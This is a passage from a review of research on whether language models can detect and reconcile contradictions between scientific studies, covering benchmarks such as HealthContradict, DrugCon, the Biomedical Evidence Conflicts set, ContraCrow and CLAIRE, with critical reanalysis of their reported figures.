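| GPT-4o | 77.5 | 97.5 | 64.5 | 94.5 | 81.1 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 80.2 | 95.5 | 42.3 | 83.3 | 78.8 |
| Meditron3-8B (medical) | 82.4 | 91.1 | 60.8 | 79.6 | 79.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 77.9 | 70.0 | 37.8 | 59.6 | 54.4 |
| Mean of six models (Han and colleagues) | 82.4 | 91.6 | 42.5 | 82.5 | 71.4 |

The right answer is "no" in 73.5% of cases, so a program that always answered "no" would score 73.5% in every column. Llama 3.1 8B scored below that when given both pages.

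When models were given only the incorrect page, they often followed it. GPT-4.1-mini answered 80% of the questions correctly from memory but only 42% after reading an incorrect page. This happened partly because the prompt told the models to answer from the text supplied. But many retrieval systems give their models a similar instruction, and they have the same weakness if the search returns only the mistaken study.

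When the model is given both pages, the instruction no longer determines the answer, and the model has to choose between them. GPT-4o chose well when the correct page came first and much less well when it came second, though 81% of its answers were still correct in that case, so it doesn't simply follow the first page. Reversing the order changed at least 13% of its answers, even though the order has no bearing on which page is true.

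Han and colleagues found the same tendency in all six of their models. Reversing the order of the two pages changed between 11.4% and 25.2% of the answers, depending on the model. Compared with giving the models no pages, providing both did not improve scores on average when the correct page came first, and lowered them by 11 points when it came second.

Zhang and colleagues concluded that medical training helps a model to use correct documents and resist wrong ones. Their main example is Meditron3-8B, a medical version of Llama 3.1 8B that scored 23 points higher than the original when it saw only the wrong page. When Han and colleagues repeated the test, the gap was under 9 points, and Meditron3-8B's score with only the wrong page fell from 61% to 43%. They formatted the prompts differently for some models, which may explain the change. Because the result varied this much between two tests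 of the same model on the same questions, it is weak support for choosing a medical model.

A model's confidence also gives little warning of a conflict. Han and colleagues found that the average gap between how confident the models were and how often they were right was about 6 percentage points with the correct page and 46 with the wrong one. When the researchers added the correct page before the wrong one, four of the six models became more certain, even though the two pages disagreed.

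Han and colleagues also trained a detector to spot answers that were confident but wrong, and used it to decide which questions a model should decline. When the wrong page came first and the models answered only the quarter or so of questions that the detector rated safest, their accuracy was 14 points higher than when they relied on confidence alone. But the detector had to be trained on examples with the same arrangement of pages, and detectors trained on other arrangements did worse than confidence alone. A real user doesn't know which document is wrong, so they can't tell which arrangement they have.

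HealthContradict has limits as evidence about science. Its documents are web pages, often chatty, and some pairs are only loosely opposed. In the coffee example, the correct page says green coffee is useful for weight loss and the wrong one says coffee can't "magically" make you lose weight, but both could be true. The test also doesn't require models to say whether the two pages disagree, so a model can get full marks from memory without detecting the contradiction. The tested models are either small or, like GPT-4o, well behind current ones.

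### Pairs of abstracts

BioConflict, a benchmark by Kirubakaran and Gagnier (2026), is closer to a reviewer's work. *Biomedical Evidence Conflicts* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes it as 250 pairs of paper abstracts with three tasks: detecting whether the two papers contradict each other, extracting the study conditions that might matter, and writing a synthesis of what the papers jointly show.

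These tasks cover much more of the job than a single label does, and they show where a model fails. A model might detect the opposition between two trials but fail to extract the dose that explains it, or extract the dose but fail to use it in the synthesis. The benchmark is small, though. If a model labelled 80% of 250 pairs correctly, the 95% interval would run from about 75% to 85%, so two models a few points apart could be equally good. Zhang, Ma and colleagues built a much larger benchmark, in which each question comes with several abstracts.

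### From pairs to a literature

A high score on pairs shows that a model can recognise when two findings contradict each other, which the rest of the process requires. But the score depends on how common contradictions are in the test, and they are likely to be much rarer in a real literature.

A hypothetical classifier that finds 90% of contradictions and wrongly flags 5% of other pairs would flag 95 pairs on a test with 100 contradictions and 100 other pairs. Of those flags, 90 would be right, a precision of 95%. In a literature where one pair in a hundred is a contradiction, the same classifier run on 10,000 pairs would flag 90 of the 100 real contradictions and 495 of the other 9,900 pairs. Its precision would fall to 15% because contradictions are rarer, and a reviewer would have to discard more than five false alarms for each real contradiction.

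Contradictions are rarer in the literature than in test sets, because the people who build test sets choose pairs that are likely to be interesting. Even after Sosa and colleagues filtered for shared topics and strongly worded claims, only 12% of their labelled pairs were contradictions. Matching claims by drug and disease first, as DrugCon does, reduces the problem.

Some disagreements don't show up in any single pair of results. For example, twenty trials of a drug might each have a standard error of 0.15 on the log scale, with ten finding a risk ratio of 0.70 and ten finding 1.05. Comparing a trial from each group gives a z of 1.91, just short of the usual threshold of 1.96, so no two trials differ significantly. Yet Q for the whole set is about 36, compared with about 19 expected by chance, and a value that high would occur less than once in a hundred times if the true effect were the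 same in every trial. A system that tested the pairs one at a time would miss this disagreement.

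## Can models tell a real conflict from a difference in study conditions?

A reader has to establish that two findings are comparable before judging whether they conflict, and Zeevi and colleagues treat these as separate steps.

### Comparability comes first

Hossain, Jennifer and colleagues (2026), in *BioDivergence*, illustrate this with two claims about colistin, an antibiotic. Laboratories class a bacterium as susceptible if a low enough concentration of the drug stops its growth. The first claim is that a cut-off of 2 mg/L correctly identifies susceptible samples of the bacterium *Acinetobacter baumannii* in Greek intensive care units. The second is that the same cut-off misclassifies 30% of resistant samples in a Thai study. A standard NLI system would label the pair a contradiction, but Hossain and colleagues attribute the disagreement to geography, the mix of strains and the laboratory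 test. Both claims might even hold within one hospital, since the first concerns susceptible bacteria and the second resistant ones.

Some systems hardly check whether two studies are comparable. *Too much evidence, too little time* (2026) describes one that scores the similarity of each pair of claims and flags a contradiction when the score is between 0.5 and 0.8 and the directions of effect differ. It counts "no effect" as the opposite of both "increases" and "decreases", so, like an NLI classifier, it could flag trials A and B from the first section. It treats pairs that score above 0.8 as duplicates, even if their directions differ. Two trials of the same dose in similar patients are likely to produce nearly identical sentences, so the system may discard some of the most comparable pairs.

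The same problem occurs in research on language models. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) compares two studies of whether models follow a document that contradicts what they learned in training. Longpre and colleagues replaced the correct name in a passage with a wrong one, and models ignored the document about 47% of the time. Xie and colleagues gave models fluent counter-evidence, and the models changed their answers about 96% of the time. Both results can be right because the documents differed. The paper reports a gap of 49 points, but it subtracts the share of answers that ignored the document in the first study from the share that followed it in the second. Comparing the shares that followed the document, about 53% and 96%, gives a gap of about 43 points.

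Abstracts often lack the details needed to judge whether studies are comparable. The abstracts in the *Biomedical Evidence Conflicts* benchmark average about 240 words, and Zhang, Ma and colleagues acknowledge that full articles contain finer details of protocols and statistics. If the dose or the definition of an outcome appears only in the methods section, a model that reads only abstracts may report a conflict that the full papers would resolve.

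Many apparent conflicts may come from differences in study conditions. Zhang, Ma and colleagues built their dataset from pairs of biomedical entities, such as a drug and a gene, for which a database listed both positive and negative findings. An AI agent then read the abstracts for each of 88,617 questions. It classified 51% as apparent disagreements explained by study conditions, 37% as compatible findings, and only 10% as conflicts that the abstracts did not reconcile. These automatic labels are rough, but they suggest that a system that flags every pair with opposing findings would mostly raise false alarms.

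### Naming the difference

DrugCon links trial conclusions about the same drug and disease, and is designed to both detect and explain contradictions between them. Lan and colleagues use counterfactual reasoning for detection, which generally means asking what would follow if something were different. For instance, a model could be asked whether one trial's conclusion could still hold if the other's were true. The system explains each contradiction using a list of ten study-level factors, including population, dosage and outcome measure.

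The benchmark contains 542 contradictory pairs from 819 abstracts. Outcome measures differ in 64.0% of the pairs, populations in 51.3%, and dosage or length of treatment in 35.6%. These shares overlap because 75.5% of the pairs involve more than one factor.

Many of these pairs may therefore be only apparent contradictions, but studies can conflict even when their conditions differ. For example, two trials might measure depression on different questionnaires and still disagree about whether the drug works. To decide whether a conflict is real, someone has to list the differences and also judge whether they could have changed the result.

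DrugCon's F1 of 0.744 for detecting contradictions is higher than that of the rule-based, supervised and NLI systems Lan and colleagues compared it with. Its F1 for identifying the factors behind the contradictions is only 0.482. A program that named the three most common factors for every pair might do as well. Those factors' shares add up to 1.51, so on average about half of its three guesses would be correct. If pairs have 2.5 factors on average, it would find 60% of them, for an F1 of about 0.55. This comparison is rough because it depends on how many factors the pairs really have and how Lan and colleagues averaged the scores. But DrugCon's explanations need checking before a reviewer relies on them.

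BioDivergence has a longer list of 13 kinds of difference in study conditions, including country, time period, strain and laboratory test. It contains 11,865 pairs of claims, and the best model that Hossain and colleagues tested reached an F1 of 0.40 at recognising disagreements due to context. Using overlapping sets of abstracts for the training and test pairs raised the score to 0.52.

The benchmark's labels are unreliable. They came from language models and simple rules, and a model from a different family agreed with only 64% of them, when chance alone would produce about 55% agreement. The benchmark also has too few direct contradictions to score, so it can't yet show whether a model can tell real conflicts from apparent ones.

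*ExAtlas* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tries to find and explain conflicts between social-science experiments. The system represents each experiment's treatment and outcome as a list of numbers, then looks for a weighted mixture of other experiments that closely resembles the one being checked. It predicts that experiment's effect by averaging the others' effects with the same weights. For example, if the mixture is 60% of an experiment with an effect of 0.4 and 40% of one with an effect of −0.1, the predicted effect is 0.2. If the experiment being checked found a negative effect, the system reports a conflict and prompts OpenAI's o3 model to explain it.

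One such conflict involved a hiring experiment in which Lee and colleagues compared recommendations for two candidates who differed only in age, one 50 and the other 25. The preferred candidate depended on the combination of two conditions.

| Department | Cooperative culture | Competitive culture |
|---|---|---|
| Product design (creativity) | Younger | Older |
| Corporate strategy (stability) | Older | Younger |

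ExAtlas flagged a conflict between the competitive product-design result and the other three. Its explanation was that the culture and the type of work jointly determine whether age helps a candidate. This is correct, but Lee and colleagues had designed the experiment to test it. The four results looked contradictory because the groups shared a treatment and an outcome and differed only in setting.

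The other management and psychology cases had the same weakness. Bao and colleagues first found no conflicts in those fields with ExAtlas, so they relaxed its matching threshold by half and obtained 13. In every case, most of the weight in the mixture came from the same paper as the target experiment. None of the 13 was a disagreement between independent teams, which is the kind that matters most in a review.

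Four doctoral students proposed their own explanations for these 13 cases and for 12 from education, then compared their explanations with the model's. The model's explanation broadly matched the students' in 61.5% of the management and psychology cases and 80.6% of the education cases. That makes the model's explanations plausible, but the students did not test whether they were true. In five cases, a student objected that the model had merely restated a known mechanism.

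For the hiring experiment, the model also made a prediction that is not in the original paper. It suggested that competition favours older candidates when employers stress accountability for results, but younger ones when they stress speed. Lee and colleagues' theory predicts that competition would favour older candidates in both cases, so one more experiment could decide between the two explanations. An explanation devised after the results is most useful when it makes a prediction that an experiment could disprove.

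### When the evidence points to an unexpected answer

Models also have expectations about what a study should find. Zeevi and colleagues used a logic puzzle with a known best answer to test whether these expectations affect how models reconcile conflicting reports.

In the simplest version, three laboratories, A, B and C, repeat some of one another's experiments under the same conditions. The true effect is therefore the same in both laboratories that run an experiment. But a copying accident may have flipped all the signs in some laboratories' records, so that increases appear as decreases. The solver has to work out whose records were flipped:

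- A and B report the same direction on an experiment they share, so either both sets of records were flipped or neither was.
- B and C report the same direction on another experiment, so the same holds for them.
- A and C report opposite directions on a third, so exactly one of them was flipped.

The first two findings imply that A and C match, which contradicts the third. Each finding is an XOR ("exclusive or") constraint, which specifies only whether two labels are the same or different. No answer satisfies all three constraints, so the task is to satisfy as many as possible. Six of the eight possible answers satisfy two constraints, and the other two satisfy none.

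The real test used 12 laboratories and 22 shared experiments, each reported separately by both laboratories involved. The solver was also given whether each of two laboratories' records had been flipped, for a total of 24 constraints. In each of 48 cases, the best answer satisfied 23 constraints, the second-best satisfied 22, and every other answer satisfied 21 or fewer.

Zeevi and colleagues then turned the constraints into short scientific reports. For example, one pair of reports described whether a virus-like molecule raised or lowered the activity of an immune gene. In one version, the alternative answer fitted expected biology much better, agreeing with 15 to 21 more of the 44 reports than the best answer did. To remove this advantage, the researchers reversed both reports of selected experiments. Laboratories that had disagreed still disagreed, so the logic of the puzzle was unchanged.

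The table shows how often two models found the best answer.

| Version of the puzzle | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Bare constraints | 96% | 90% |
| Reports, with biology favouring the alternative | 27% | 65% |
| Reports, with that preference removed | 79% | 77% |
| Biology favours the alternative; model asked to formalise the evidence | 44% | 88% |
| The same, with the paired design stated | 92% | 85% |

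Claude Opus 5 could clearly solve the puzzle, but when biology favoured the alternative answer, it chose that answer in 34 of the 48 cases. Without the biological preference, it did so only once. Claude's score rose from 44% to 92% when the request to formalise came with a sentence stating that two laboratories had independently performed each experiment, even though the sentence did not identify which reports belonged together.

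GPT-5.6 Sol was less sensitive to the biological preference. Its score rose by 12.5 points when the preference was removed (95% interval −4 to 29), which is compatible with either no effect or a fairly large one. Asking it to formalise seemed to be enough, and also stating the paired design brought no further gain. Other GPT models did worse. When biology favoured the alternative, GPT-5.6 Terra found the best answer in only 27% of cases, the same as Claude Opus 5, and Claude Sonnet 5 never found it, although Sonnet solved 92% of the puzzles when given only the constraints.

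The alternative was the wrong answer within the puzzle because it requires two failures, and the prompts allowed for only one inconsistent relation. The right answer is less clear in real research, and Zeevi and colleagues say that following the constraints more closely is not inherently better science. If many reports contradicted well-established biology, a researcher could reasonably suspect the reports before rejecting the biology. But a model that favors established biology without disclosing this in its output could also explain away a surprising but true result.

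The experiment has other limits. The reports are artificial, and GPT-5.6 Sol helped write the descriptions and proposed the "expected" biology, which may have made the task easier for it. Zeevi and colleagues saw only the final answers, so they can't tell whether a model paired the wrong reports or paired the right ones and then chose the familiar conclusion.

### Writing the setting into the claim

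If models do better when a prompt states how the findings are related, a database of claims could record that information too. *Beyond Natural Language* (He and Liu, 2026) proposes a formal language, LARA, in which each claim can include the setting where it holds. A checking program, not a language model, then applies fixed rules to decide whether claims conflict.

Their examples come from research on pruning, which makes a neural network smaller by removing parts of it. Suppose one claim is that a pruning method is more accurate than a rival, and another is that it isn't. If both claims have the same setting label, the program counts each against the other and marks both as contested. If one label refers to a lightly pruned model on one test and the other to a heavily pruned model on another test, the program marks no conflict and leaves both claims uncontested. It then records an open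 question, rather than agreement, and requests an experiment that measures both methods in a shared setting.

In this system, trials A and C from the first section would not conflict if they were labeled "10 mg" and "40 mg", but they would if both were labeled only "adults with an irregular heartbeat". The broader label would create a false conflict. Labels can also be so narrow that they hide real conflicts, since "patients over 60" and "patients over 65" would count as different settings although the difference might not matter.

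He and Liu encoded these examples by hand and leave researchers to judge whether the labels describe the experiments faithfully. Across a large literature, a model would probably have to write the labels, and it could omit a dose or a population, as it does in summaries. But a person could inspect the labels to see why the program did or did not report a conflict.

### Sorting conflicts and settling them

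Some disagreements remain after accounting for all the reported study conditions. The *Biomedical Evidence Conflicts* benchmark tests whether models recognise these cases and what they conclude from them. It has 3,602 questions, each with two to four abstracts, and divides the evidence into four states.

| State of the evidence | Example question | What the abstracts report | Expected answer |
|---|---|---|---|
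| Compatible | How is the drug interferon linked to a low white blood cell count? | Interferon is linked to low counts, and adding another drug reduces the risk | Combine the findings |
| Apparent conflict | How does oxidised LDL cholesterol affect the release of the protein cytochrome c? | Release rises in human artery muscle cells, but a related process weakens in a type of immune cell | Answer for the cell type in question |
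| Substantive conflict | How does the hormone ANP affect the enzyme renin? | Some rat studies find stimulation and others inhibition | Choose the better-supported conclusion and mention the opposing evidence |
| Insufficient evidence | How does sodium affect the hormone prolactin? | The studies cover only prolactin's effect on sodium | Say that the abstracts don't answer the question |

"Substantive conflict" is close to a contradiction between studies as defined earlier, but it is judged from the abstracts alone. The full papers might still reveal a difference in study conditions that explains the disagreement.

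Two reviewers checked a sample of 5,000 questions, and a language model then filtered the ones they had confirmed. Of the 1,500 sampled questions that the AI agent had labelled substantive conflicts, only 780 passed both checks, compared with 1,440 of the 1,500 it had labelled compatible. One reason is that the reviewers kept a substantive conflict only if one conclusion was clearly better supported. The benchmark therefore leaves out evenly balanced disputes.

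Zhang, Ma and colleagues tested eight models. They first asked each model to name the state of the evidence. In a separate test, they gave each model the state of the evidence and instructions for handling it, asked for an answer, and measured how often its main conclusion matched the reviewers'. All figures in the table are percentages.

| Model | State recognised | Match: compatible | Match: apparent | Match: substantive | Match: insufficient |
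|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 78 | 92 | 93 | 34 | 100 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 79 | 96 | 93 | 19 | 100 |
| MiniMax-M3.1-Flash | 75 | 95 | 93 | 13 | 100 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 62 | 92 | 92 | 10 | 100 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 59 | 85 | 82 | 12 | 96 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 62 | 89 | 77 | 4 | 99 |
| MedGemma-27B (medical) | 57 | 86 | 81 | 11 | 53 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 50 | 84 | 72 | 7 | 58 |

A program that always answered "compatible" would be right 40% of the time, and the weakest models were not far above that. On average, the models recognised 48% of apparent conflicts and 51% of substantive ones. They tended to underestimate disagreement, calling 30% of the apparent conflicts "compatible" and 35% of the substantive conflicts "apparent". The second error is more serious because it can lead readers to attribute a disagreement to study conditions when the abstracts do not support that explanation.

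The high scores on questions about apparent conflicts overstate the models' ability. Zhang, Ma and colleagues wrote the relevant condition into these questions, for example by specifying human artery muscle cells, so the model only had to find the study that matched. A user who doesn't know that the cell type matters won't specify it, and the model then has to discover the difference itself.

On substantive conflicts, the best model matched the reviewers only 34% of the time. In 69% of the 5,376 wrong answers, the model did not choose a main conclusion. In another 15%, it chose one that an abstract supported but the reviewers had not preferred. Misunderstanding the abstracts accounted for just 1.5%. Another model assigned these categories, so the shares are approximate.

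Stronger models made a choice more often. Gemini 3.6 Flash failed to choose in only 32% of its wrong answers, and in 42% it reached a different conclusion that had some support. One question was about the gene variant MTHFR 677TT and bowel cancer. The reviewers concluded that the variant raises the risk, but Gemini relied on a meta-analysis among the abstracts and answered that it lowers the risk. Reviewers usually give a meta-analysis considerable weight, so Gemini's answer is not clearly an error.

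Refusing to choose can also be reasonable, but a model that abstains on a substantive conflict fails under the grading rules, "even if scientifically defensible". However, the models were clearly told to pick the better-supported conclusion and mention the evidence against it, and the reviewers kept only questions where they thought this was possible. The low scores therefore reflect both a real weakness in weighing studies and a disagreement about how decisive an answer should be.

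Telling the models which state applied did little to improve their judgement. On substantive conflicts, the share of answers that met the requirements rose from 5% to 15%, but agreement with the reviewers' conclusions rose by less than one point. The answers also became less consistent, because some models picked a conclusion and then reversed it when they listed its limitations. Zhang, Ma and colleagues also tried having Qwen3.6-35B-A3B extract the conditions and findings into a table before answering. This used 2.4 times as much text and did not improve the results.

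Newer models, or models that reason more, might do better. Zhang, Ma and colleagues turned reasoning off for GPT-6.1 Terra and the Qwen models and set it to a minimum for Gemini. The exact figures also depend on the grader. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, one of the tested models, graded all the answers. When Gemini regraded a sample of 144 answers to questions about substantive conflicts, it accepted 24% of the conclusions, while DeepSeek had accepted 15%. Both graders accepted more than 85% of the conclusions in each of the other three states.

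## How many contradictions do models find when they have to search for them?

In most of the tests so far, the model received the conflicting findings. A researcher who wants to know whether other studies dispute a claim doesn't have these findings in advance, so the model has to find the opposing study before it can judge it. FutureHouse made the first large attempt at this in 2024 with ContraCrow, which checks each claim in a biology paper against the literature. FutureHouse's announcement, *PaperQA2*, explains that contradictions between papers can lead to new discoveries.

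### How ContraCrow works

ContraCrow relies on PaperQA2, an agent that searches for papers and answers questions from them. It processes a paper as follows:

1. A model reads the paper in pieces of up to 5,000 characters and extracts candidate claims.
2. A model scores each claim out of 10 for quality and generality, and the program drops any claim that scores below 8.
3. For each remaining claim, PaperQA2 writes keyword searches and collects papers. It can change its keywords if the results are poor, and it can follow citations from a useful paper in both directions.
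4. PaperQA2 ranks passages by their similarity to the claim. A model summarises the closest ones and scores their relevance, and up to 15 go forward.
5. Claude 3.5 Sonnet compares the claim with these passages and chooses a point on an 11-point scale, from 0 for explicit agreement to 10 for explicit contradiction. A 5 means that there is no evidence either way. ContraCrow flags any claim that scores 8 or more.

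The search agent PaperQA2 was about as good as trained people at finding a specific fact. Skarlinski and colleagues wrote 248 questions, most of which could be answered only from the body of one particular paper. PaperQA2 answered 66% correctly. People who had, or were studying for, a PhD in biology or a related science answered 68% correctly when given about a week and full internet access.

To test ContraCrow, the researchers turned half of the usable questions into true statements and half into false ones, each contradicted by a known paper. ContraCrow's AUC was 0.842, which is the probability that it gives a randomly chosen false statement a higher contradiction score than a randomly chosen true one. Guessing would give an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect score is 1. At the threshold of 8, accuracy was 73%, precision was 88%, and ContraCrow wrongly flagged 7% of the true statements.

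These figures imply that ContraCrow missed about half of the false statements, even though each had a paper that refuted it. With equal numbers of true and false statements, precision equals r / (r + 0.07), where r is recall, so a precision of 0.88 gives a recall of about 51%. Working back from the accuracy gives 53%.

### How experts judged the results

Skarlinski and colleagues then ran ContraCrow on 93 randomly selected biology papers. It flagged 6.85% of the 3,180 claims, or 2.34 per paper. Five experts each reviewed 20 of the flagged claims and agreed with ContraCrow's conclusion on 70% of the 100 reviewed. Applying that rate to all the flagged claims gives 1.64 contradictions per paper.

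Experts confirmed claims with scores of 9 or 10 no more often than claims with a score of 8. The paper also reports an F1 of 0.82 for this test, but this adds no information beyond the 70% precision. The experts reviewed only claims that ContraCrow had flagged, so recall was 100% by construction and F1 depended only on precision.

The experts could also see ContraCrow's reasoning, which may have persuaded some of them. Skarlinski and colleagues therefore ran a smaller test in which experts read the same passages without the reasoning. It covered 30 claims, 20 of which ContraCrow had flagged. Pairs of experts gave the same yes-or-no answer 75.5% of the time, but experts agreed with ContraCrow only 60.4% of the time. Random guessing would produce 50% agreement. The researchers suspect that ContraCrow was overconfident. The figures are rough because the test covered so few claims, but they suggest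 the 70% is too high.

Neither test established whether the studies were comparable. Experts were told to judge only the supplied text and not consult the source papers, so they often could not have checked whether a different dose or cell type explained the disagreement. Some flagged claims were out of date. For example, a 1985 paper reported that certain proteins occur only in the fluid interior of human fibroblasts, but later studies found them in other parts of the cell.

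Skarlinski and colleagues call 1.64 contradictions per paper a lower bound because ContraCrow misses some. But the count probably also includes many contradictions that are only apparent, so it can't be treated as a lower bound on strict contradictions.

### What the benchmark predicts for real papers

Half of the benchmark's statements were false. Contradictions are probably much rarer in real papers, so precision should fall, as it did for the hypothetical classifier earlier. If p is the share of claims that other papers contradict, precision is

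precision = 0.51p / (0.51p + 0.07(1 − p))

The table applies this formula to 1,000 claims.

| Share of claims contradicted | Correct flags | False flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 10 | 69 | 13% |
| 10% | 51 | 63 | 45% |
| 24% | 122 | 53 | 70% |
| 50% (the benchmark) | 255 | 35 | 88% |

By this arithmetic, experts would uphold 70% of the flags only if about a quarter of all claims were contradicted. In that case, ContraCrow would have flagged about 175 of every 1,000 claims, but it flagged only 68 or 69. Even if no claims were contradicted, the benchmark's error rate would produce 70 false flags per 1,000 claims, slightly more than ContraCrow's total.

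The error rate must therefore have been lower on real papers. If experts were right to reject 30% of the flags, ContraCrow wrongly flagged about 2% of claims rather than 7%. One likely reason is that many claims in a paper are not addressed by any other paper, and ContraCrow handles those well. When the researchers gave it 42 statements that no published work addressed, it found no evidence about 98% of them. In the benchmark, by contrast, every statement had a paper that addressed it.

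Recall on real papers is unknown. If it was also about 51%, other papers contradict roughly 9% of the claims, or 3.2 claims per paper. But this estimate is subject to the same problems as the experts' 70%, and real contradictions may be harder to recognise than statements made false by swapping in a wrong answer.

### Inconsistencies across Wikipedia

*Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models*, by Semnani, Burapacheep and colleagues, tests a similar search on Wikipedia, where contradictions are rare. Its system, CLAIRE, takes one fact and looks for anything else in the encyclopedia that contradicts it.

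Searching for contradictions differs from ordinary fact-checking, which can stop at the first good evidence. For example, a Wikipedia table gave 1492 as the year the title Duke of Châtellerault was created. A fact-checker that found the table would mark the date as supported. CLAIRE has to keep searching, and two other passages show that the first duke was born in 1492 and received the title in 1515.

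CLAIRE alternates between searching and checking, so it can use what it finds in one passage to guide the next search. It can also look up what distinguishes two people with the same name, or ask a model to explain a technical term. At the end it gives the fact a score between 0 and 1 and shows the evidence to a person, who decides.

The researchers ran CLAIRE on 700 randomly chosen facts. It flagged 44, and people confirmed 23 of them, a precision of 52% (95% interval 38% to 66%). They conclude that at least 3.3% of facts in the English Wikipedia contradict another fact there (99% interval 1.6% to 5.0%). CLAIRE flagged about the same share of facts as ContraCrow did of claims, and a substantial part of both systems' flags was wrong.

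That precision is good enough for a tool whose users check every result. Eight experienced Wikipedia editors each spent 30 minutes looking for inconsistencies in one article with CLAIRE and 30 minutes on another article with any other tools they liked, including chatbots. They found 64.7% more inconsistencies with CLAIRE. The study was small. The researchers had also chosen articles they knew contained several inconsistencies, so the benefit on a typical article would probably be smaller.

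CLAIRE did much worse without a person. On a test set of 478 facts, 41% of them inconsistent, it had an AUC of 0.751 and an accuracy of 69%. Calling every fact consistent would give an accuracy of 59%. A simpler system that searched once and then judged all the results together had an AUC of 0.730, so the repeated searching added little.

Many of CLAIRE's false flags came from missing context. It confused people who shared a name, compared facts from different periods and treated rounded numbers as conflicts. More than half of the confirmed inconsistencies in Wikipedia were numerical, often a date that was off by one year, and two different dates for the same event can't both be right. Scientific claims depend on context even more, because two trials can report different numbers and both be sound.

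### Why recall is hard to measure

No one seems to have measured recall over a whole scientific literature. Researchers would need to know every contradiction in it, including those that no system found. Semnani and colleagues similarly note that one contradictory passage proves a fact is inconsistent, but no practical amount of reading proves that no such passage exists. Their annotators read an average of 21 passages, out of the whole encyclopedia, for each fact they labelled consistent.

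Checking a random sample of the claims that a system did not flag would help, but someone would still have to search the literature for each claim. The sample would also have to be large. If ContraCrow missed contradictions for 5% of unflagged claims, an expert would have to research 200 of them to find about ten with missed contradictions.

Another approach is to pool the results of several systems. *SCICOQA* (Baumgärtner and Gurevych, 2026) does this for a related problem, discrepancies between the method a paper describes and what its published code does. For 20 papers, it combined the discrepancies already on record with all the new ones that three models reported and a person confirmed, for a total of 129.

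| Model | Precision | Recall against the pool |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95% | 41% |
| GPT-5 | 88% | 51% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 70% | 56% |

The pool omits any discrepancy that all three models missed and nobody had previously reported, so these recall figures are probably too high. The same method could work for contradictions between studies, but the confirmed cases would have to come from systems that search in different ways, because systems that search alike would miss the same contradictions.

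### Finding the place to look

ContraCrow and CLAIRE start with a particular claim and look for evidence about it. A reader who asks whether anything in a paper is inconsistent has no particular claim to start from. In *Not Search, but Scan*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) call the first task searching and the second scanning. They tested 15 models on 1,800 questions about errors in scientific papers, without indicating where the errors were. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest, with 30 out of 100 on a scale that combines finding the error, citing the right evidence and explaining it. None of the eight retrieval methods they tried improved scores significantly. Retrieval finds text that resembles a query, and a reader who doesn't yet suspect anything has no useful query to enter.

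The study of a suspected cancer virus by Kokkas and colleagues shows how much it matters whether models have to search for contradictions. A person had found 13 contradictions within single papers, such as two passages that give different numbers for the same thing. The researchers first asked the models a question about contradictions while giving them the whole paper, then gave them only the passages, tables or figures in which a contradiction occurred.

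| Model | Found in full papers | Found in isolated passages | Extra ones found in full papers | False reports in full papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1 of 13 | 12 of 13 | 5 | 2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1 of 13 | 11 of 13 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 0 of 13 | 9 of 13 | 0 | 4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0 of 13 | No results | 3 | 1 |

The models could recognise nearly all of these contradictions but almost never noticed them unaided. Kokkas and colleagues attribute this to the length of the papers. They may be right, but the papers fitted within the models' limits, and the two tests also differed in other ways. When the models read the full papers, only one of the 77 questions they had to answer was about contradictions, and they may have given each question little attention. Giving the models isolated passages also showed them where the problem was.

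GPT-5's score of 1 out of 13 understates its performance, because the person who made the list missed contradictions too. GPT-5 found five real ones that were not on the list, so the papers contained at least 18. GPT-5 therefore found six, at most a third of the total, and the person found 13, at most 72%. A person and a model working on the same paper would have found more than either did alone.

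In *FLAWS*, Xi, Rao and colleagues (2025) told models directly to look for errors. They had used a model to plant 713 errors in machine-learning papers, each serious enough to undermine a main claim. GPT-5 did best. The planted error was among the ten passages it ranked most suspicious in 39% of cases, and among the top three in only 19%. Planted errors, at least, were therefore hard to find even when models were told to look for them.

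### Figures that disagree with the text

In a more detailed experiment from November 2026, *When Figures Disagree with Text*, Zhang, Qiu and colleagues separated being told to look for conflicts from knowing where to look. They collected 31 manuscripts in which peer reviewers had found a figure or table that conflicted with the text. According to one caption, the third of three setups handles text, but the diagram showed a photograph going into it.

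Six models reviewed the full manuscripts without being told that anything was wrong. Of 1,445 reviews, 61% mentioned the flawed figure, but only 3.3% identified the conflict. The reviews mentioned a nearby sound figure almost as often as the flawed one. A model can therefore describe a figure fluently without having compared it with the text.

In a separate run, the researchers changed the request by naming the figure without saying that it was flawed, asking the model to check for contradictions, or both. The table shows how often the reviews identified the conflict.

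| | No request to check | Request to check for contradictions |
|---|---|---|
| Figure not named | 4.3% | 7.0% |
| Figure named | 20.4% | 17.2% |

Naming the figure raised the rate by 16 points (95% interval 9 to 24). Asking the model to check had no clear effect, whether or not the figure was named. This is discouraging because most users who worry about contradictions would add such a request to their prompt.

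Zhang, Qiu and colleagues also let each model choose what to check. The model listed the figures most central to the paper's argument and then examined the top three. It identified the conflict 4.8% of the time, about the same as with no help. The top three included the flawed figure in only 34% of runs, since the most central figures are not necessarily the ones with errors. Ranking figures by how likely they are to be wrong might work better, but the researchers did not test this.

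The rates are probably too high. Two models graded the reviews, and two of the researchers confirmed only ten of the 19 successes they checked. The comparison between conditions is more reliable, as long as the graders were equally lenient in each. Knowing where to look solves only part of the problem, since about four in five reviews missed the conflict even with the figure named.

In 20 of the manuscripts, the conflicting evidence appeared only in the drawing. When the models received just the text of these papers, none of their 120 reviews identified the conflict. PaperQA2 converts papers to text before reading them, so ContraCrow would miss a contradiction that depends on the shape of a curve.

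### Papers that disagree with their code

To find discrepancies between a paper and its code, a model has to compare two long documents, which is closer to comparing two studies. Baumgärtner and Gurevych's full set has 543 artificial discrepancies and 92 real ones, which come from public bug reports and from papers by teams who had tried to reproduce the work. The models were given the paper and the code and asked to list every discrepancy.

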